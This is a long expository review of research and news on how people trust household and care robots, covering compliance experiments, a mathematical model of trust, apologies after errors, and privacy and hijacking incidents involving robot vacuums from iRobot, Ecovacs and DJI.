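Usage figures can also leave unclear who chose to use the robot. In *Co-STAR*, nine people with dementia completed nearly half of the daily sessions their robot offered, which is more than usual when carers lead such therapy. But relatives often helped to start the sessions and sometimes joined in. A mother may have completed a session because her daughter trusted the robot to do her good and she enjoyed her daughter's company, whether or not she trusted the robot herself.

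Relatives who use a care robot may also have to help it when it fails. In a laboratory experiment for his thesis, Bajones had pairs of people build Lego models with a robot while a hidden operator made the robot get lost or stuck. The person who had given it the last command was usually the one who helped. In a family living with dementia, that helper is likely to be the carer, who already has a lot of work. Downs calls the extra work a "dual burden", though one carer she interviewed said the benefits outweighed it. Downs also notes that the project could not offer round-the-clock technical help, which the Hobbit team had provided.

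People seem more willing to live with a robot when it has outside support. In *User Feedback and Remote Supervision for Assisted Living with Mobile Robots*, Luperto (2022) found that remote supervision increased acceptance of autonomous robots that spent a total of 130 weeks in ten older people's apartments. The study measured acceptance, not trust, and people may have trusted the supervisors to notice faults they would have missed themselves. If so, their reliance on the robots would be reasonable only while someone was supervising them.

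## An experiment on which requests people accept from a faulty robot

Care robots also tell people what to do, such as take a tablet or drink some water. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire that tested whether people stop following a robot's instructions after seeing it make mistakes. People who met a faulty robot rated it less trustworthy than people who met a working one did, but they were about as willing to do what it asked.

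### Lunch at a friend's house

The experiment took place in the university's Robot House, which is set up like an ordinary home. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time, supposedly to make and eat lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant greeted them instead.

The robot carried out some visitors' choices correctly and drove smoothly to its destination, but with the others it got a choice wrong and sometimes set off in the wrong direction. After people had seen how well it worked, the robot made four odd requests. It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. Then it invited them to pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and gave them the password to the friend's account.

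Most people in both groups followed the requests, and the share who did so did not differ significantly between the groups. The kind of request did matter, including whether its effects could be undone. A visitor can take letters back out of the bin, but can't get orange juice out of the soil or forget a friend's private messages. The likeliest explanation is that people hesitated more before doing something permanent.

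With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the faults. For example, if each group had 20 people, and 18 complied with a request from the working robot but only 12 with one from the faulty robot, a standard test would not have found the difference significant. The results make a very large drop in compliance unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

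### Why people went along

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues sorted people's written explanations of what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 had followed instructions without questioning them, which the researchers call "autopilot". Eight mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally act that way. Six expressed regret, including one who thought in hindsight that they probably shouldn't have put the letters in the bin.

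The researchers did not ask directly whether people had complied because they were in an experiment, so more than eight may have done so. Some participants brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. But participants followed some requests more readily than others, which suggests they weren't simply obeying the experimenter. Obedience may still explain much of the compliance if people were willing to obey only up to a point.

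People may also have assumed that nothing bad could happen. Salem and colleagues note that participants in an approved university study may feel safe even when a task looks risky. Participants also had little to lose by complying, because the letters, plant and laptop belonged to a fictional friend.

Curiosity also played a part. Some people said in interviews that they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked. Novelty should matter less in a home where the robot has been making requests for months.

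There are some signs of overtrust. One participant expected a robot "to always give me the right answer and the right thing." But following a faulty robot's request can be sensible, because a robot that drives badly may still pass on a message correctly. This argument is weaker here because the faulty robot had also got people's own choices wrong, which gave them some reason to doubt that it had understood what the friend wanted done with the letters.

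Since the faults lowered the ratings without clearly lowering compliance, the simplest explanation is that compliance in this experiment depended little on trust. The ratings are also an uncertain measure of trust in the robot. Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, ask whether people who fill in such questionnaires are rating the robot or the researcher who programmed it. They ran two laboratory studies with 160 participants in all. In the first, a robot talked people through building a toy car. Errors had only a weak effect on trust, and the type of error made no significant difference. Flook and colleagues argue that researchers need other ways to assess trust.

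Serena Booth spent a month steering a wheeled robot up to people at Harvard student residences and having it ask them to open doors that needed a keycard. According to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, people on their own let the robot in 19% of the time and out 40% of the time. Groups let it in 71% of the time, according to the robotics site Robohub, and only one of the 108 participants asked the robot about card access. The low figure for people on their own suggests that Salem and colleagues' laboratory setting raised compliance, but the robot and the request were different, and it takes less effort to walk past a robot at a door than to refuse one in a kitchen.

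### Guests and owners

Like guests, the Hertfordshire participants had just met the robot and didn't know whether the friend had already dealt with the letters. Their behaviour is probably a better guide to how a babysitter or a new carer would treat a household's robot than to how its owner would, because an owner would know that orange juice is bad for the plant.

Owners also have time to learn from the consequences of following a robot's bad advice, which people don't have in a single visit. Someone who throws away a tax bill on the robot's advice will hear from the tax office, and will probably read the envelopes next time. Salem and colleagues suggest that the six people who expressed regret might act differently if they met the robot again. In the Hobbit trials, three weeks were enough for people to learn which of the care robot's functions worked.

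Months of use could also make people less careful. An owner whose robot has given 200 sensible reminders may no longer think about the next one. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. Their experiment didn't test this, because participants saw the faults within minutes of meeting the robot, before it had a long record of working correctly.

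### The same robot, different requests

*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed evidence that compliance depends on the request. The researchers showed videos of two robots, one with a partly human shape and one a small box on wheels, to 46 people at a university. In the videos, a robot asked the viewer to follow it during a fire alarm, to hand over a driving licence or other identification, or to unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that it said had malfunctioned. The researchers then asked people whether they would comply, and why.

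| Request | Would comply with the human-shaped robot | Would comply with the box on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% |
| Unplug the other robot | 66% | 88% |
| Hand over identification | 25% | 38% |

Using a different request changed the share of people who would comply by up to 68 percentage points, while using a different robot changed that share by at most 22. The robot's appearance had opposite effects in different situations. Some people thought the larger robot looked like a policeman or a guide, which helped in a fire, but more people would have handed their identification to the smaller one, which some found cute.

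Someone who hears a fire alarm has good reason to leave whatever they think of the robot, so the table doesn't show that people trusted the robots more in a fire. Weerawardhana and colleagues therefore object to treating compliance as a measure of trust. They criticise an influential experiment in which people followed a robot during a simulated emergency even though they had already seen it go wrong. The experimenters asked participants afterwards whether using the robot meant they trusted it, and the question may have prompted them to say yes.

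In a second study, 50 people online ranked different assurances that the robot might add to its request. The most common first choice for the fire and the cable was to repeat the request with no assurance. For the identification, it was the background information that the robot was choosing people at random. People may want reasons mainly when a request could put something personal at risk, although the average rankings showed this less clearly.

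In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues studied trust itself, varying how much harm a robot's errors did. In one study, 154 people followed an interactive story about a virtual robot. In the other, six people met a real one repeatedly over three weeks. Errors reduced trust more when they had severe consequences or came early. Six people are too few to settle much, and the 154 faced no real harm from the errors. Still, the results are evidence that people judge a robot partly by how much harm its mistakes do, as the idea of task-graded trust implies.

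### From a cup of water to a pan of hot oil

A household can't test a robot on every task before relying on it, so people guess from the tasks they have seen. Researchers call this the transfer of trust. In the pilot study *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), people worked with a robot that had already failed at either a related or an unrelated task. The researchers expected people to trust the robot more after an unrelated failure. The results leaned that way, but the study had only nine participants, and the researchers found flaws in its design.

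The banana-cutting experiment that Moorman and colleagues planned would test a situation closer to what a household faces. Participants would first watch a video of the robot learning with a small plastic knife and vitamins. They would then watch nine trials with a large metal knife and medicines labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics. The robot would succeed about 80% of the time in these trials. At the end, participants would consider a list of tasks, including some unlike anything they had seen.

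Under this plan, however, everyone goes from the safer version to the more dangerous one, so a fall in trust could come from the sharper knife or from watching the robot fail. A comparison group that saw the same successes and failures with the plastic knife would help separate these two causes.

A family's trust in its robot should carry over from one job to another only as far as the two jobs need the same skills. Suppose the family has watched the robot carry 20 cups of water to the living room without a spill, and is deciding whether to let it carry a pan of hot oil across the kitchen. The robot can evidently find its way, avoid the dog and keep a cup level, all of which would help with the pan. But the pan is heavier and has one long handle, and the family has never seen the robot grip anything like that.

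The same goes for failures. If the robot spilled a cup because it hit the door frame, it might well hit the frame with the pan too, but a cup left behind because the robot didn't recognise the cup's pattern tells the family little about how it would carry the oil.

The family should treat pans and cups differently even if the robot handled both equally well. If each trip saves a minute and a spilled cup takes five minutes to mop up, using the robot for cups saves time overall as long as it spills fewer than one in five. Twenty clean trips are good evidence that it does, because a robot that spilled one cup in five would make twenty trips without a spill only about 1% of the time.

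A bad burn could make somebody lose a week, or about 10,000 minutes. By the same reckoning, which leaves out the pain, the family should hand over the pan only if the robot spills it less than once in 10,000 trips. To establish that with 95% confidence from experience alone, they would have to see about 30,000 pans carried without an accident, which would take 82 years at one pan a day.

So no amount of watching at home will justify trusting the robot with hot oil. The family could look for other evidence, such as the manufacturer's tests with heavy pans, or let the oil cool first so that a spill would make the floor greasy rather than burn someone. Swiss families made a similar judgment when they kept their robot vacuums out of wet bathrooms.

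### When the robot and a person's memory disagree

A family can see whether a robot has spilled something in the kitchen, but a robot that contradicts what a person remembers is harder to judge, because the person has to decide which of the two is wrong. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Who Should I Believe?*, using videos of a Furhat, a talking robot head, playing a family's healthcare assistant. In the videos, someone comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does, then says that it is 4 pm and time for their medicine, but the person remembers the time as 5 pm.

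The 176 participants each watched one of four versions and answered as if they were that person. In two versions, the robot stated only the time. In the other two, it gave details from its records, including that the schedule had been changed on an iPad through the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.

Of the participants, 113 chose to take the medicine at the robot's time and 53 at the remembered time. One would not take it, and nine gave another answer. Neither the explanation nor the robot's manner significantly affected the choice or ratings on a trust questionnaire. People who followed the robot gave it slightly higher trust ratings than those who relied on memory, but that difference was not significant either.

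The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong. Half of those who heard no explanation thought the person had made a mistake, such as by misremembering, compared with 22% of those who heard it. The explanation also made people more likely to think someone else had changed the robot's information (35%, compared with 5%).

| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People who gave it | Share who followed the robot |
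|---|---|---|
| The person's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A change of clocks or time zone | 16 | 63% |
| A fault or wrong setting in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 34% |

Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these results. That seems too harsh for the people who thought they had misremembered, because a written schedule is often more reliable than memory and it makes sense for them to follow it. Better evidence of overtrust is that 28 of the 70 people who blamed the robot or someone else's changes still took the medicine at the robot's time, though they may have thought that an hour made little difference. People also gave their reasons after they had chosen, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

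The participants risked nothing, and the multiple-choice question did not list the most sensible option, checking the prescription. Anyone who wanted to do that had to choose "other". The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow such a robot at home, where the medicine box is usually close enough to check.

The disagreement was about when to take a dose. A disagreement about whether the person had already taken it could be more dangerous. If a man remembers taking his tablet and the robot tells him he hasn't, he could take a double dose if he believes it. Salem and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a malfunctioning robot repeats a reminder to someone with dementia, who takes the medicine each time. For some medicines a missed dose is worse than a double one, so neither the robot nor the person's memory should automatically be trusted over the other.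 A pill box with a compartment for each day would usually show whether the dose had been taken, without relying on either.

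## How repeated errors lower trust and what restores it

People who meet a faulty robot in an experiment usually see only a few successes and failures. A household that owns a robot may see hundreds of good runs with a failure every few weeks, and how much each failure lowers trust depends partly on what came before it. Trust can be roughly described as a running count in which failures weigh more than successes.

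### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, a and b, set the shape of the curve, and its mean, a/(a + b), is the predicted trust. Each success by the robot adds a fixed amount to a, which raises the prediction, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b, which lowers it.

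Suppose a new owner starts with a and b both at 2. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 4 to b. These numbers are illustrative.

| Point in time | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 6 | 0.79 |
| After 44 more successes | 66 | 6 | 0.92 |

The failure lowers the owner's trust to about where it was after five or six successes, but she now needs 44 more successes to regain the lost trust, because each success raises trust less when b is larger. If she runs the robot twice a week, that takes about five months.

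At a trust of 0.92, a is 11 times as large as b, so it takes 44 successes to offset each failure. A robot that fails more often than once in 45 runs therefore can't keep her trust that high, however long she owns it. If it succeeds 90% of the time, her trust eventually settles at about 0.69. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because she may know the success rate and still mind the failures a great deal.

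Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings about threats. The warnings were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did.

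The model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung much more than it predicted, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. The experiment also took about an hour, so it can't show whether people keep such a count over months.

Other researchers have also seen trust fall faster than it grows. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust rose gradually as people worked with a robot and dropped by more after each mistake. This doesn't prove that people give failures extra weight, because trust that is already high has little room to rise. If the owner in the example weighed successes and failures equally, adding 1 for each, then after 20 successes another success would raise her trust by 0.003 and a failure would lower it by 0.037.

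### When an error does the most damage

In the model, early failures lower trust the most. A failure on the first run halves the owner's trust, from 0.50 to 0.25, while a failure after 200 successes lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.97. But the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, which is 0.79 after 20 successes and one failure, whenever the failure happened.

Real people's trust in a robot seems to depend on when its errors occur. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments on this. Xu and Howard found that robots that began well tended to keep people's trust, while early errors usually led to a lasting decline. Rossi and colleagues also found that early errors reduced trust more than later ones. But Desai and colleagues found that trust fell more drastically when a reliable robot became unreliable than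 when a robot had failed all along.

These results are compatible. A bad start may affect how people interpret everything that follows, and people who never trusted a robot much have little trust to lose when it fails again.

A strong reaction to a late decline in performance can also be sensible. Suppose a robot has succeeded 200 times when a software update makes it fail half the time. In the model, the owner's trust would still be 0.83 after ten more successes and ten failures, because the long record outweighs the recent failures. An owner would do better to discount the old record, which is a poor guide to the new software. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability stays the same.

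The kind of error also affects how trust breaks. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a 2025 study of trust repair, separated failures of competence from violations of integrity. Competence failures affected people's trust in the robot's performance, while integrity violations did more damage to their moral trust. A home robot that breaks a plate has failed in competence. One that reports the dishes clean without having washed them may seem dishonest, even if the cause is a faulty sensor.

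There is less evidence on whether errors on easy tasks lower trust more than errors on hard ones. Manor and colleagues assumed they would. In one part of their experiment, a robot recommended answers to nine puzzles, and the researchers had it get the three easiest right so that it would not seem to be malfunctioning. All participants saw the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption.

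When a robot fails an easy task, people can reasonably assume it will also fail a harder task that includes the easy one. A robot that can't pick up a shirt can't fold it. But people tend to judge difficulty by what they find easy themselves, and a robot may fold shirts well yet fail to find a sock under the bed.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Many researchers have tested whether a robot can restore trust by what it says after an error. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, all of which included a comparison with no attempt at repair. Attempts at repair helped, and apologies and explanations helped most, but Esterwood said the overall effect was too small to matter in practice. Earlier, in *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert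 (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports an experiment in which 30 students worked with a robot dog that carried an arm and a small screen. When the robot succeeded, it showed a happy face. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. In the delivery task, trust averaged 76.5 out of 100 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the lost trust. In the information task, the recovery was 38%. The study had no comparison in which the robot failed and didn't try to repair trust, so some of the recovery could have come from the passage of time. The sad face and the spoken apology were always used together, so their effects can't be separated.

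The trust questionnaire also covered friendliness and communication, and these ratings recovered best. After the apology for the failed delivery, they rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, while competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The difference makes sense because an apology shows that a robot can communicate but not that it will bring the right number of bricks next time. An overall trust score that combines these ratings can make an apology look more effective than it was.

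Webb and colleagues tracked trust more closely as it recovered. In their 20-minute computer game, 38 people fought fires with a robot teammate that refused a call for help halfway through. Half the players were told only that it was busy, and the others were told that it first had to help someone leave the building. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

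| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot said only that it was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Robot explained the refusal | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but the people who heard it had almost fully recovered by the end. A gap as large as the final one would arise by chance about 3% of the time. However, on a longer questionnaire that people filled in before and after the game, scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points out of 100) as without it (6.4). The refusal was also justified, so the explanation corrected a misunderstanding. A robot that has made a real error, such as dropping a glass, may not be able to justify what it did.

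Trust is harder to restore after repeated errors. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with 240 people, and none of the four had fully restored trust after three errors (World Economic Forum, 2023). Esterwood told the University of Michigan that a robot may never get the chance to show that it has improved after its mistakes.

Three errors may not do permanent damage. In the illustrative model, three failures straight after the first 20 successes would lower trust from 0.92 to 0.61, and the owner would need 132 more successes to regain it. Webb and colleagues similarly note that people may not have had time to recover between errors. An experiment with too few good runs after the third error can't show whether trust would recover over several months of good runs at home.

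A household robot should probably not promise to stop dropping glasses unless something about it has changed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. However, *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that promising to do better, justifying the mistake and denying it each repaired trust in a game. Denial still seems a poor choice in a home, where people can see the broken glass. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

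Most of these experiments involved a single session, but *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (Lim, Robb and colleagues, 2023) reports on a robot barista that ran for six weeks in a university common room. The robot, a talking head connected to a coffee machine, offered each person one free drink a day. People rated their satisfaction after each drink. Seven predictors together explained about a third of the variation in satisfaction, and the strongest, by a narrow margin, was whether the person had received the right drink. The robot apologised about once per visit on average, and at most ten times, but the number of apologies was not one of the seven predictors.

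The study can't show how trust changed after a wrong drink, because satisfaction is not the same as trust and few people answered the questions about trust. The researchers had planned to ask these after every third coffee, but received only 12 questionnaires from eight people. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed the surveys at both the start and the end. Those who trusted the robot more at the end also found it more useful, though either opinion could have caused the other. Most people answered the robot's spoken questions while they waited, so asking a single question about trust then might have worked better than the questionnaire.

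### Robots that seem to care

A robot's manner can affect trust even when its work is poor. In the main part of Manor and colleagues' experiment, 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes outdoors and decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. It found useful cubes for half of the students but only one for the other half. In each half, some students had an attentive dog that followed them, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The others had a dog that kept its distance and ignored them.

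In interviews afterwards, 68% of participants with the attentive but unreliable dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the inattentive, unreliable dog. Among participants with a reliable dog, the share was about 70% whether or not the dog was attentive. Trust questionnaires showed the same pattern. One participant trusted the attentive dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it".

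The students then worked on the nine puzzles, and the dog recommended a wrong answer on five. Students who had searched with the attentive but unreliable dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had searched with a reliable one, while those who had searched with the unreliable, inattentive dog copied fewer. Some students may have reached the same wrong answers on their own, but this should have happened about equally in all groups.

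This looks like overtrust, because following someone around a garden doesn't show that the dog can solve puzzles. The researchers had also told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. But nobody found out whether the puzzle answers were right, and the experiment ended after one session. An owner who kept acting on bad advice would eventually see the results.

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) found a similar advantage for a robot that offered encouragement and help during a detective puzzle. Among 24 people, it scored 67 out of 100 on one trust scale, compared with 39 for a robot that mostly just answered questions. The two groups solved about the same amount of the puzzle. But the encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in more of its turns, so people may have trusted it partly because it was useful. When the researchers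 included five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the estimated advantage shrank by about half and could have been due to chance.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied what happens when an expressive robot starts to make mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and spoke the same words without moving to the rest.

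In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot Pepper tried in every session to change a man's mind about which item would be most useful on a desert island and how to rank five paintings. Pepper made no errors in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

In the faulty session, trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and the robot's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. The loss of influence probably overstates the loss of trust, because Pepper's arguments had become worse, and people can reject an illogical argument even from someone they trust.

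When the expressive robot made errors, activity increased in two areas at the front of the brain involved in noticing broken expectations and working out what others intend. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the robot less. The researchers interpret this as wariness and did not find the same pattern with the motionless robot.

Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. Krueger told Drexel that a charming robot loses more trust when it makes mistakes, but the evidence for this larger loss is less clear than that suggests. All the participants were young men, and the faulty session came last, when they may have been tired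 or bored. Additional analyses with the order varied gave small effects in the same direction.

The robot dog and Pepper may have had different effects because they made different mistakes. The dog failed to find cubes but stayed attentive throughout. Pepper interrupted people and made irrelevant remarks, which contradicted the attention its nodding had suggested. Attentive behaviour may make people more forgiving of poor skill but not of rudeness. The dog also performed poorly from the start, whereas Pepper behaved well for two sessions before it changed, like the reliable robots that became unreliable in Desai and colleagues' experiment.

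The two studies also measured different things. Manor and colleagues compared how much people trusted different robots at the end, while the Pepper study tracked how each man's trust changed. An attentive robot could start with more trust than an inattentive one, lose just as much after an error and still end up more trusted. Researchers could test this by having the same robot make both kinds of mistake, with and without attentive behaviour, over several weeks in people's homes.

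### What the model leaves out

Guo and Yang's model counts every failure equally, whether a robot spills water or scalds someone. A simple remedy would be to give serious failures more weight. If a serious failure added 20 to b instead of 4, one such failure after the robot's first 20 successes would lower the owner's trust from 0.92 to 0.50, and the robot would need 220 more successes to bring it back to 0.92. But somebody would have to work out the right weights, which would differ between households, since a soaked carpet matters less to a family that was about to replace it.

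In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) propose an experiment to test whether the severity of an error changes which apology works best. They expect a humorous apology to restore more trust than a plain one after a minor error, but to lose that advantage or backfire after a serious one. They had not run the experiment when they published the plan.

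The model also leaves out blame. If a vacuum jams on a sock that its owner left on the floor, the model would count a failure, but the owner may not blame the vacuum. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* cites an experiment in which construction workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed the robot. Blame may also explain why some Atlanta households forgave their vacuum in the first month, when the model predicts the largest drops in trust. Those households thought the vacuum was still learning its way around.

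It is less clear whether a robot should blame an outside cause for its error. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment in which explanations that blamed external factors repaired trust best. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites other work in which apologies that accepted responsibility did better than denials. For a household, the accuracy of the explanation matters most. If a robot blames the rug, the owner can move it, but the robot will get stuck again if the fault was in its wheels.

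Finally, the model assumes that people see at once whether the robot has succeeded, which isn't always so. In an example from Guo and Yang, a robot reminds an older person of a medical appointment, and the person learns only on arriving that the doctor had moved it. People never discover some failures, which may include some of the Hobbit robot's missed reminders.

Suppose a robot waters the plants correctly 90% of the time, and its owner notices only half of its failures and mistakes the rest for successes. With the illustrative weights, her trust would settle at about 0.83, compared with 0.69 if she noticed every failure.

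## Leaked images, hijacked vacuums and robots switched off by their makers

An owner can see that a robot forgot to water a plant, but some failures leave no sign in the home. A robot with a camera and an internet connection depends on its maker to protect its recordings and keep strangers away from its controls. Many robots also stop working properly if the maker's servers go offline. Trust in the maker is the attitude that the company will look after these things. It can break even when the robot works as well as ever, for example when a vacuum's pictures leak onto the internet.

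Most of the evidence about such breaks comes from journalists, who recorded what a few owners said and did. They did not measure trust.

### Pictures from test Roombas

Between 2019 and 2022, iRobot had people test development versions of its Roombas in their homes. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the testers knew the robots were filming. Their agreements and a sticker on the robot mentioned video, and iRobot encouraged them to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. The main agreement also let iRobot use the images for machine learning, but the agreements that testers showed the magazine never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images.

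The robots sent their pictures to iRobot, which shared them with firms such as Scale AI. These firms hire contractors around the world to label the objects in each picture, so that software can learn to recognise a shoe or a dog's mess. In 2020, contractors in Venezuela posted at least 15 pictures from development versions of the Roomba J7 to online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy of about eight or nine. Eileen Guo, the reporter who investigated the leak, explains in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the contractors were asking one another for help with unfamiliar objects and did not mean to violate anyone's privacy.

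About ten testers contacted the magazine after its first report in December 2022. Greg, an engineer who had tested more than 50 products, called iRobot's failure "a violation of trust" and said he wouldn't buy one of its vacuums. B, who had received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recordings, admitted he had only wanted a free product, but he had still expected some protection. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had been open about the filming but objected to the weak controls that let a contractor export the pictures.

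People who contact a reporter are probably angrier than those who don't, so these ten can't show how most testers felt. They complained about the company, not the robot's cleaning. At least one had liked his test Roomba enough to buy one later.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in the 15 pictures. It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify other testers. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the sharing of images as necessary for training and stressed that they came from paid data collectors and employees, not customers. The company also told Marketplace that the J series robots it sells automatically delete any image in which they detect a person. If so, customers ran much less risk than testers, but they can't confirm the deletion by watching the robot clean.

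Product reviews would not have warned them either. Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas*, a privacy guide for shoppers, quotes a security review of another model, the i3, that found no issues. Such a review can show whether a vacuum is easy to hack, but not what a contractor on another continent will do with its images.

### Strangers at the controls

Sean Kelly, an Australian with twin toddlers and a baby, bought an Ecovacs Deebot X2 in 2023 as an ordinary customer, not a volunteer tester. He chose it because he thought it would have the best security available, according to *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024). Fell's team at ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, showed that they could secretly photograph a consenting owner through an Ecovacs robot without entering the building.

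Security researchers already knew about some of the robot's weaknesses. A four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the camera and the remote control, but only the phone app checked it, not the robot or the company's server. Anyone who could get around the app could therefore skip the PIN. Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke warned Ecovacs and then explained the flaw at a hacking conference in December 2023, but few owners would have heard about it.

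ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that five months later, on 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his X2 began to make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He thought this was a glitch, so he changed his password, restarted the robot and sat down again beside his wife and 13-year-old son. Almost immediately the robot moved, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker. Swenson switched it off, put it in the garage and never used it again.

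On the same day, someone used an X2 in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog. Five days later, an owner in El Paso unplugged his robot after a voice shouted slurs at him through it.

Ecovacs told Swenson that someone had obtained his password, probably by trying passwords stolen from other websites. That can't be the whole explanation, because the PIN should have stopped someone who had only the password. The intruder also came back after Swenson changed his password, although an old login may have stayed open. Swenson said nobody at Ecovacs told him about the PIN flaw, and a senior employee who phoned him seemed not to believe him. Ecovacs later said it had fixed the flaw, which Giese disputed, and promised owners a security upgrade in November.

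Swenson was glad that the intruder was loud. His younger children showered on the same floor, and a quiet intruder could have watched them without him knowing. The robot was meant to play a warning sound whenever someone viewed the camera, but an intruder could turn the sound off remotely. The three owners found out because an intruder wanted to frighten or annoy them, so it is impossible to tell from their cases how many other people had an intruder who stayed quiet.

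*Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI* quotes a further ABC report that Ecovacs itself used photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI. Ecovacs said these customers were "willingly participating" in a product improvement programme. The Roomba testers had also signed agreements, but many still had no clear idea what would happen to their recordings.

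In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a man in Barcelona, accidentally gained access to the cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 other people's robot vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He had wanted to drive his new DJI Romo, a vacuum that costs about $2,000, with a video game controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the digital key that proved he was its owner. The servers accepted the key but did not limit his access to his own robot.

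Azdoufal reported the flaw and showed a journalist from The Verge what he could do, as described in *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of The Verge's report. He typed in the serial number of a Romo that belonged to the journalist's colleague and could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left. Within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. DJI had by then blocked his access to other people's cameras and controls. But about half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the previous week.

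DJI later acknowledged that its first fix, on 8 February, had missed some of its servers, and said that a second, on 10 February, had covered the rest. It said that strangers had rarely used the flaw, and that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own robots. DJI installed the fixes automatically and told owners that they didn't need to do anything. This protected people who never read technology news, but it also meant that an owner could easily never hear about the flaw.

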